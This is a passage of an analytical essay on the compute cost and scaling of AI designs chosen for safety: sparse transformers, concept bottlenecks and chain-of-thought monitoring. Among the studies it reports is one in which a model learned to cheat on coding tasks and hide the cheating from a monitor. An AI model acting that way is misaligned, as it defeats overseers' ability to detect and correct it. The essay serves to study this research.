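The symmetric transformer led at every compute budget, with about half the loss of the ordinary one. Its fitted exponent was slightly lower (0.236 compared with 0.268), but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the lead may well be a constant factor. If the exponents are equal, the ordinary transformer never catches up. If the central estimates are right, it catches up at about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred million times the compute of the largest run in the experiment.

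On the same central estimates, the ordinary transformer needs about 21 times as much compute as the symmetric one to reach the same loss at the smallest budget, and about 9 times as much at the largest. But Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and report that two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. Much of the advantage could disappear if the symmetric design runs slowly on real chips.

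The symmetric design's lead over the ordinary transformer was much larger with less data. Augmenting the data with random rotations closed this gap when the ordinary transformer trained on the same examples thousands of times. It made no difference when each example appeared only once, and the symmetric design kept its lead. So random rotations can make up for a shortage of data, but the experiment provides no evidence that they save compute when data are plentiful.

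Even the ordinary transformer had some physics built in, because both networks moved each object as a rigid whole. This constraint had improved results substantially in early tests.

### Is the built-in assumption exactly true?

The symmetry in these two experiments is exact, so a network that respects it rules out only wrong answers. The LSTM's fixed amount of memory can also rule out right ones, because a word can depend on something many pages earlier, and a longer text might require more than the memory can hold. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes the transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts.

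A false assumption can also raise a design's irreducible loss. If the design cannot represent the right answer, some of its error will remain however much compute it gets. The crossover formula then no longer applies, because it requires both designs to have the same irreducible loss. In the invented example, giving the structured design an extra irreducible loss of 0.1, only a tenth of its initial loss, moves the crossover from a million units of compute to about 11,000. A structured design with a higher irreducible loss eventually does worse than the general one, even if it has the better exponent.

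But an exact assumption does not guarantee a growing lead. The assumption was exact in both the force-field and the falling-object experiments, yet only the force fields showed a clear difference in exponents. AlphaFold 3 managed without built-in rotational symmetry, even though proteins obey it too. A general network may learn a simple truth easily, and a design that builds it in may be slow or awkward to extend. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh find the size of their effect puzzling, because a molecule with n atoms has about 3n degrees of freedom and rotation accounts for only three of them. Removing those three shouldn't make the task much simpler. They call for a theory to explain the result.

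Work on more specialised structure fits the same pattern, though less neatly. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small transformers on seven datasets of prose, code and mathematics. They replaced the standard activation functions with curves tuned to one dataset, so only 128 numbers carried over from the tuning. On each of the seven datasets, networks tuned to that dataset did better than standard ones. But networks tuned on mathematics did worse than standard ones on prose and code, and most of those curves did not transfer well even to other types of mathematics question.

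An assumption that suits one domain can be wrong in another, and a general system has to work in all of them. When Teney and colleagues trained one model on all the types of mathematics question, tuning raised its accuracy by 1.3%, compared with 3.5% to 7.5% for models that specialised in one type. The improvement on mathematics held steady with more training data and deeper models. But none of their models had more than 120 million parameters, and they leave open whether the gains on language would persist in larger ones. The curves were also learned in training, so they show that specialised structure can help, but not that people can design it by hand.

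In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built in an assumption that is closer to exactly true. They wanted language models to write fast programs for graphics chips. A human programmer usually gets a program to run, then makes it correct, then makes it faster, and the researchers made their system's search follow the same order. Little is lost by getting the program to run first, because a program that doesn't run can't be correct. The staged search beat the existing methods they compared it with, across several model sizes.

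They chose this task because checking each program takes minutes. Their hypothesis is named after the feedback information loop, the time a system waits to learn whether its answer was right. In games and mathematics, a system can get feedback on millions of answers quickly, but a chemical experiment may take weeks. If each check takes an hour, a million checks run one after another take 114 years.

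That figure assumes one check at a time, and a thousand laboratories working in parallel would need only about six weeks. Still, the argument suggests a limit on the power law in compute, because a developer without enough feedback can't turn extra compute into better performance at the usual rate. The structured design could then keep its lead even if the general method has the better exponent.

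*The Illusion of Replacement* gives examples of researchers who removed structure and later put some of it back. Models that read proteins as strings of letters regained a separate channel for three-dimensional shape, and chemistry models regained tools for tracking rings and branches of atoms. These are real features of molecules, so it isn't surprising that they remained useful. But the review is mainly about whether language models can handle such data once it has been converted to text. Sutton would probably prefer to train a general network on the original data, and the review treats one such model for tables as a strong competitor.

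### What this implies for language and general agency

Language has no known exact symmetry comparable to rotation in physics. Swapping two words can change the meaning of a sentence, and even a paraphrase often changes the tone. Planning a project and running a company have no known exact symmetry either. Designers can build in useful approximate symmetries, but these may start to hurt performance once a system is good enough for the exceptions to matter.

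Researchers disagree about whether architecture can change the exponent for language. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of today's language models fix the exponents, and that details of the architecture and the data change only the coefficient. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) attribute the exponent to the text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict how loss falls with more data by measuring how quickly the link between two tokens weakens with distance and how much a longer context helps in guessing the next token. Their predictions closely matched results from two styles of transformer on two datasets.

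If Liu and Gore are right, a safer design that keeps the basic features of a transformer would trail by a constant factor as scale grows. But they describe their claim as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and Chen and colleagues report evidence against it. Chen and colleagues started with a shallower transformer, added layers partway through training, and changed how signals pass between blocks of layers. The compute-equivalent gain rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.55 at 10^20. A run with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit did slightly better than their curve predicted. But when they gave one of the modified designs the standard transformer's training settings, its improvement in the scaling exponent disappeared.

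The gap does grow with scale, but slowly. In a second set of runs on different text, Chen and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs and project 2.7 at 10^25. If a safer transformer had a disadvantage of the same size, the ratio of compute it needs to what its rival needs would less than double while training runs grew a hundred thousand times larger. That could matter in a close race, but it is far less severe than the LSTM's collapse.

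Designs that people can inspect may need to depart much further from a standard transformer. Conjecture wants systems to reason in human-like ways, and davidad wants people to be able to understand an AI's model of the world. Separating that model from the planner need not exclude any correct answer, but requiring people to understand it might, because some patterns in the world may be too complicated for anyone to follow. A readable model would have to leave those patterns out, so its error could not fall as low, and a general method would probably overtake it eventually.

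Some parts of reasoning follow exact rules. A proof checker never has to accept an invalid step to perform better, and the rules of arithmetic still hold at larger scale. A safer design might do best to put its engineered structure in those parts. But it would still have to translate a messy situation into formal terms before the rules could help, and no exact rules govern that translation.

The designers of an inspectable system could measure its headroom directly by training it and an ordinary transformer over at least a hundredfold range of compute, tuning each separately. This need not be expensive, since Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs. It would be harder to trust the fitted line at the scale of the largest training runs, which use thousands or millions of times more compute than the measured runs.

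## What do designs chosen for safety cost today?

Measuring headroom makes sense only if the safer design starts out ahead. Most of the structured designs discussed so far did, because researchers had added the structure to get better results. If AlphaFold 2's triangle updates had made its predictions worse, its designers would have removed them. Sutton writes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. That may be partly because researchers discard the knowledge that doesn't help.

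Designers may keep a part that lowers accuracy if it makes the system easier to inspect, so structure added for safety isn't always selected for performance. Sutton's observation therefore doesn't show that a safer design can be competitive even for a while. The reply that it only has to compete through the critical period needs separate evidence about how much performance such designs give up.

In the crossover formula, the safer design may start with a higher loss. If it does, and its scaling exponent is no better than its rival's, it never takes the lead. It can still be competitive, but only if the gap starts small and doesn't grow much with scale.

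In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike suggests measuring the gap by how much extra compute the safer model needs, when in use, to match the unmodified model's performance. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This figure doesn't include development costs or delays before release.

Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. But he thinks a tenfold or even a hundredfold cost might be acceptable for AI systems that do safety research, because they don't have to win customers. If this research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could probably afford.

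The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But that training made the model more useful without making it much easier to inspect, and inspectable designs have so far been harder to get without a tax.

### Transformers with few connections

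The largest measured disadvantage of a design chosen for safety comes from OpenAI research. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most of the connections are missing. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, each neuron connects to many others and takes part in many unrelated computations. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A neuron with only a few connections can't take part in as many computations, and people have fewer connections to trace.

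The training works as follows:

1. The model starts as a fairly standard transformer with all its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) in use.
2. After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero.
3. It keeps fewer and fewer weights over roughly the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 remain in the sparsest models.
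4. It also limits how many of the model's internal signals can be active at once, to about one in four.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. To test whether people could understand the models, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

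For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the job when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Disabling only the circuit made performance on the task collapse, so the models were relying on these circuits, at least on these tasks.

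The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, which is small enough to describe in full. An early layer produces one signal that marks any opening quote and another that distinguishes single quotes from double. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

A second circuit, which counts brackets, judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did start closing nested lists wrongly as they got longer. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Being able to predict failures from a network's wiring is much of what people want from inspectable AI.

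Even so, the researchers explained only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. They doubt anyone could trace the bracket circuit without knowing its task in advance. Many nodes in circuits for harder tasks still do several jobs at once.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Much of the gap arises because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues worked on software that skips the zeros, but their training setup could not yet use it.

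The researchers expect better training methods and software to make sparse networks more efficient. But they argue that even a chip built for them could not make them as efficient as dense networks, because it would need extra space for wires that can connect any number to any other. They conclude that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

That would be hard to afford even for Leike's safety research. If the research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a hundredfold increase would make it cost as much as the model, and a thousandfold increase would make it cost ten times as much.

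When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and its circuits became smaller, so the trade-off between capability and interpretability improves with size. But a larger model also takes more compute. They report that matching a dense model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute and don't break this range down by model size, so we can't tell whether the multiple rises or falls as models grow. They also haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

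### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model might help explain a competitive dense model even if it can't compete itself. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them at every layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's internal signals into the sparse model's and back. During training, a computation sometimes starts in one model and finishes in the other, and the sparse model and the bridges learn to make the result match the dense model's own output.

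People can then find a circuit in the sparse model, change one part of it, and translate the change into the dense model. In one test, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type to look like the signal for a single quote. Translating this change into the dense model made it much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, also worked, but the effect was weaker.

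If bridges between dense and sparse models worked at scale, the safer design would have to do less under the limited-time reply. The dense model would perform the tasks, and the sparse one would only have to match it closely enough for people to use it to explain the dense one. The developer would pay for a second model, but the first would lose no capability.

The second model could still be prohibitively expensive. To follow a leading model in everything it does, a sparse model would need roughly the same range of abilities, which brings back the hundredfold increase in compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusals. That seems sensible, but deciding whether to deceive someone may draw on much more of a model's knowledge than closing a string in code does, so the sparse model might still need a broad range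 of abilities. They also propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, hoping to find circuits that also appear in stronger dense models.

### Forcing predictions through concepts

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers five approaches to building interpretability into a network, including weight sparsity. The company Guide Labs uses a different approach and claims a far smaller overhead. Its paper *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a "concept module", a bottleneck that every prediction must pass through in the form of concepts people can understand. The company says this adds "a fixed tax", meaning a small overhead that stays the same as the model grows.

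In the terms used earlier, the claim is that the module changes the coefficient but not the exponent. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's researchers fitted scaling laws to measure the module's effect, both in models that write one token after another and in diffusion models. According to Guide Labs' summary of that report, the models span a thousandfold range of training compute, and capability and interpretability both improve with scale. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that larger models separate concepts more cleanly and learn them more reliably.

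Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This is a weaker test than comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that lacks the module, because good data or careful tuning could hide the performance lost to the module. The figures also come from a company that promotes the approach, so independent replication matters more here than usual. If the performance penalty does prove small and constant, that would be the best news in this section for the limited-time reply, because developers would never be forced to drop the safer design.

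A constant tax up to 8 billion parameters also doesn't rule out a higher irreducible loss, which is a risk for any model limited to concepts that people understand. A small extra error is hard to detect while total error is still high, and it matters only once better models have removed most of the rest.

The designs from Guide Labs and OpenAI also differ in how much they explain. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI can follow a decision through individual weights from beginning to end. Guide Labs' concept module shows which concepts a prediction relied on, but not how the network decided that a concept applied. Someone worried about a model that hides its intentions would want to know both.

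### Readable reasoning and the monitorability tax

Readable reasoning is a much lighter constraint. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers, and a person or another AI system can check them for signs of cheating or deception. Designers only need to keep the model reasoning in ordinary language and avoid training that makes the text less informative, without prescribing the steps themselves. At least for now, the chain of thought serves performance as well as safety. Models solve hard problems better with it, which gives designers a commercial reason to keep it.

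OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and introduces 13 evaluations to measure it. In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

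Larger models may be harder to monitor, because they do more computation for every token and so can solve more of a problem without writing anything down. OpenAI trained models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute (pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding problems. It found that a smaller model reasoning at length could often match the capability of a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor.

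OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model has to write many more tokens, so it uses more compute for each answer. With that compute, a developer could instead let the large model reason for longer and get slightly better answers that are harder to monitor. OpenAI describes the capability loss as small but gives no single figure for it.

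The result is tentative because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model was a clear outlier. OpenAI also tested capability on the same kinds of problems the models had trained on, and ignored the time users spend waiting for a longer answer.

The tax could also grow. If large models get better at solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning, a developer who wants informative reasoning will have to use a model that is further behind the most capable one available. OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, but warned that this might not hold for much larger runs. It has since reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

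A cheaper option is to question the model afterwards. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", and gave a monitor the reasoning they wrote before answering. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The new reasoning revealed more than the answers did. The cost could be very low, since a developer can ask these questions only in suspicious cases.

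### Training models to be easier to monitor

Two papers from October 2026 try to improve monitorability through training instead of choosing a smaller model. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning makes its answer easier to predict. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns roughly

`[log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log average p(answer | each attempt's reasoning)] / answer length`

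Here p is the probability that the model itself assigns to the answer. Suppose that, with two attempts, an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other attempt's. The reward is positive because 0.8 is above the average of 0.5. If the probability is 0.5 after either attempt's reasoning, the reward is zero, because the reasoning didn't indicate which answer would follow.

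The method concentrates on the least informative attempts. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, since it could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code. The training uses no monitor or examples of misbehaviour, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular monitor.

Anwar and colleagues applied this to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. Its accuracy hardly changed on science and general knowledge questions and rose by up to three points on competition mathematics, but its reasoning got longer. On the science questions, the average went from 71 sentences to 81 with a strict penalty and 115 with a looser one. The reasoning of a smaller model judging ethical dilemmas roughly doubled in length. Across these tests, output was 1.1 to 2.2 times as long as before. These increases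 are tiny compared with the overhead of sparse transformers, but nearly all of them would exceed Leike's 10% limit for competitive markets.

Developers have a reason to shorten a model's reasoning, because shorter reasoning costs less. When Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to be brief, its typical reasoning on science questions shrank from 681 tokens to 230, and its monitorability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. They report that their method then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the savings. However, an appendix table gives the retrained model a score of 3.47, slightly below the 3.48 it had before retraining. The numbers may come from separate rounds of judging, but the size of the recovery remains unclear.

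They also tried to repair a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor. Cheating fell from 86% of attempts to 27%. The monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheats, up from about 1%, but it still missed most of them.

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) pair ordinary prompts with versions that add a hint, new evidence or pressure to behave badly, and train the model to explain how the addition affected its decision. They tried three training methods on three models, with three monitors for each. Average monitorability, the main measure, rose in all 27 combinations, by anywhere from almost nothing to 30 points out of 100. A stricter measure rose in 26 of them.

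Their main results don't include tests of general ability, so we don't know how much the training reduces it, if at all. One of the methods may also reduce safety in a way that is easy to miss. It gives the highest reward when the model does what the prompt pushes it to do and admits this in its reasoning, even if the prompt pushes it to deceive someone. A model that ignores the pressure gets no reward. This might make a model more honest in its reasoning about deception but also more willing to deceive, and anyone using the method should check for that.

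### Proposals without a price

Some of the more ambitious safer designs have no comparable cost figures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals, related to davidad's, in which software checks an AI's plans against a model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. The papers that introduced these ideas set out research programmes and report no trained system whose cost we could compare with an ordinary model's.

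Safer designs might have bigger drawbacks than the extra compute they need. For guaranteed-safe AI, much of the expense could come from building the model of the world and stating formally what is safe. Leike would call this a development tax, and a developer could spread it over many uses. The main drawback of Scientist AI may be the work it can't do. Many customers want AI that acts for them, and a system that only answers questions won't satisfy them, however cheap it is.

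So far, the designs with less overhead explain less about how a model works. Chain of thought adds little overhead, but it can leave out whatever the model works out between one written token and the next. Sparse circuits leave out much less, but the researchers developing them don't expect leading developers to accept the overhead. Only Guide Labs claims to have measured how its design's overhead changes with scale.

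| Design | Cost compared with an ordinary model | Scale tested | Does the cost change with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, for training and use | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Unknown, though larger models offer a better trade-off between capability and interpretability |
| Concept module | A small overhead, according to the company | Up to 8 billion parameters | Constant, according to the company |
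| Smaller model that reasons for longer | More compute per answer, or a small loss of capability | A hundredfold range of pretraining compute | Unknown, may grow |
| Training for informative reasoning | About 1.1 to 2.2 times as much reasoning text, with no clear loss of accuracy | Models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters | Unknown |
| Training to disclose influences | No figure in the main results | 4 to 24 billion parameters | Unknown |
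| Scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI | No figure in the original proposals | None in the original proposals | Unknown |

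## How quickly does growing compute overtake a structured design?

A safer design that needs 100 times as much compute as its rival might be only a year or two behind the best models, because leading developers' compute grows so fast. OpenAI's sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much. Whether such a design is close enough depends on how quickly compute grows and how long a lag developers and their customers will accept.

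If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of k in

`T = ln(k) / ln(g)`

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. When a structured design is in the lead, k is its headroom, and T is the time left before a general method catches up. When a safer design is already behind and always needs k times as much compute, T is how far it trails.

### How long a lead lasts

The compute that developers use to train their largest language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, 100-fold headroom lasts about 2.9 years, and million-fold headroom about 8.6 years.

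Errors affect these times less than they affect the crossover compute. In the earlier invented example, narrowing the gap between the exponents from 0.05 to 0.04 raised the crossover compute 34-fold, but if compute grows fivefold a year, that delays the crossover by only 2.2 years.

The amount of compute researchers start with can matter more than how fast it grows. Researchers who started from the largest run in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment with falling objects, and increased their compute fivefold a year, would need more than eleven years to reach the estimated crossover at about 10^27 FLOPs. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. A company willing to use that much compute to simulate falling objects could get within a factor of two of the crossover immediately. So in a small field,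 the gap between current compute and the crossover can close as soon as someone with a large compute budget enters. This is less of a risk for a structured design for general-purpose AI, because its rivals already train with the largest compute budgets.

### How far a costly design trails

A design that is behind also gains from better algorithms, which are counted in effective compute, or physical training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A design that needs ten times as much compute as its rival then performs as well as the rival did about 10 months ago, when effective compute was a tenth of what it is now. A design that needs 100 times as much lags by about 20 months, and one that needs 1,000 times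 as much lags by about 2.6 years. If sparse transformers needed the same multiple of compute at full scale as they do now, they would trail by between 20 months and 2.6 years.

These lags assume that the safer design gains as much from new algorithms as its rival does. If it gains nothing, its effective compute grows fivefold a year while its rival's grows 15-fold. A design that at first needs 10 times as much compute to match its rival then needs 30 times as much after one year and 270 times as much after three. Its lag grows by nearly five months a year, from 10 months at the start to about 25 after three years.

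New algorithms can also shorten a lead. If compute grows fivefold a year and new algorithms help both designs as much as a further tripling of compute each year would, headroom shrinks 15-fold a year, and 100-fold headroom lasts 20 months instead of 2.9 years. If the algorithms help only the general method, the lead ends even sooner. With the exponents from the invented example (0.10 for the structured design and 0.15 for the general one), a threefold yearly gain for the general method alone divides the crossover compute by 3^(0.15/0.05), or 27, each year. Combined with the fivefold growth in compute, this shrinks headroom 135-fold a year, so 100-fold headroom lasts about 11 months.

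How much a safer design benefits from algorithmic progress depends on where that progress comes from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, which is hard to explain by design changes alone. A safer design that learns from text could also benefit from better data.

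Other improvements may work only for a particular architecture. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute at larger scales. A safer design that is mostly a transformer could probably keep these savings, but one as different from a transformer as an LSTM is might not. Using the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, each time an LSTM's compute grows fivefold, the ratio of its compute to that of a transformer with the same performance rises by more than half, even if nobody invents anything new.

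### How fast compute and algorithms are improving

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, so 100-fold headroom could last from 2.6 to 3.3 years. Epoch AI's longer series, which starts in 2010 and includes other kinds of AI, shows growth of 4.4-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses the fivefold figure, and calculates that the largest training runs could use roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if the trend continued. In that case, a structured design with less than 3,000-fold headroom would lose its lead by 2030.

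The most recent part of this trend is less certain because developers often don't disclose how much compute they use. *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more. The figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the later training that produces reasoning models.

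Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms bring a sixfold gain each year. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of extra compute, they had to know how much a model improves when only its compute grows. They had suitable data for only three model families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and the yearly gain could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold depending on the family.

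The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after pretraining. It tracks how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each level of capability has fallen. The median across levels is a 16-fold drop per year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60-fold.

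This measures how quickly developers catch up, so it may overstate how quickly the best models improve. A developer can reach an existing level of capability with less compute by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation is much less useful for going beyond the best existing model. However, a safer design that trails would have to catch up, and its designers could use distillation too.

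*The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the 2024 estimate, offers a newer guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Its author has little trust in any of these numbers. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that algorithms improve 5^12-fold a year, or about 244 million-fold. He also concedes that his earlier work wrongly assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any time. Correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

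The table combines each estimate with fivefold growth in physical compute. It assumes that the safer design benefits fully from new algorithms.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Lag at 10-fold cost | Lag at 100-fold cost | Lag at 1,000-fold cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 17 months | 34 months | 52 months |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 15-fold | 10 months | 20 months | 31 months |
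| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 30-fold | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 80-fold | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 300-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |

The highest estimate of algorithmic progress is 20 times the lowest, but using it only halves the lag. The shorter lag doesn't mean the safer design is any better, because when progress is faster, each month of lag is a larger gap in capability.

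We can also measure the gap in capability instead of months. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With algorithms held fixed, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points (0.28 to 0.46, depending on the family of models). A design that needs ten times as much compute for the same capability would therefore be more than a third of the way back from GPT-5 to GPT-4. If it needed 1,000 times as much, the gap would be slightly larger than the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

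### What could slow the growth

Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar rises by only about 49%. At that rate, if training a leading model cost $1 billion today, training one in three years would cost $43 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and argues that building new capacity faster would require dramatic economic changes.

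The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Once they have most of it, their growth will depend on how fast the total grows. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, 100-fold headroom would last five years instead of 2.9.

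Developers have also been making their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would need more data centre space. The largest AI data centres already use almost a gigawatt of electricity, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a new site of that size takes about two years to build. A shortage of power or memory chips would make it harder to add capacity. Even so, Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030.

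A slowdown in compute growth helps a structured design that is ahead, because its lead lasts longer, but does less for a safer design that is behind. If physical compute grew 2.5-fold a year and better algorithms still multiplied its effect by three, a safer design that needs 100 times the compute would lag by 27 months instead of 20, with the same gap in capability. Algorithmic progress might slow down too, since some improvements save a lot of compute only at large scale.

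Growth could also accelerate, and the formula does not work as written if g keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures.

### How much lag the market accepts

Developers rarely keep the lead for long. GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead by June 2026 and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Some led by less than the margin of error, so a stricter count would make several of the leads longer. Companies also overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until the company released o1, which led for another 98, so OpenAI stayed in front for more than six months.

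We can rearrange the formula as `k = g^T` to find how much extra compute corresponds to a given lag. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lag of seven weeks corresponds to needing about 1.4 times the rival's compute. A leading developer with a typical lead would therefore lose first place by adopting a safer design that needed more than about 40% extra training compute. The 10% tax that Leike thought might already be too much would set the developer back by about 13 days, if we apply it to training.

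But a design that loses first place can still keep some of its customers. Many people use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, although the best of them lag behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimates that the average lag was four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in the period before. The lag rises to six months if an open model must beat the closed model's score rather than come within the margin of error. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. Chinese models, many of which are open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

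The next table converts these lags into costs, for the slowest and fastest estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Lag | Cost if effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Cost if it grows 300-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median lead of the top model) | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 months (open-weight models) | 2.5 times | 6.7 times |
| 7 months (Chinese models) | 4.9 times | 28 times |

If a safer design could find users while trailing by as much as open-weight models do, it could probably use two to seven times as much compute as its rival. Ten times as much might be acceptable if people tolerate a somewhat longer lag or algorithms improve very quickly. Using 100 times as much would mean a lag of almost ten months even at the fastest rate, which is longer than any of the averages in the table.

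This comparison may be too generous to safer designs. People choose open-weight models partly because they can adapt them and run them on their own computers, and often because the models are cheap. A safer design would need an advantage of its own to make up for its lag. Being easy to inspect might be enough for the bank with its scorecard, but many other customers would have little reason to care.

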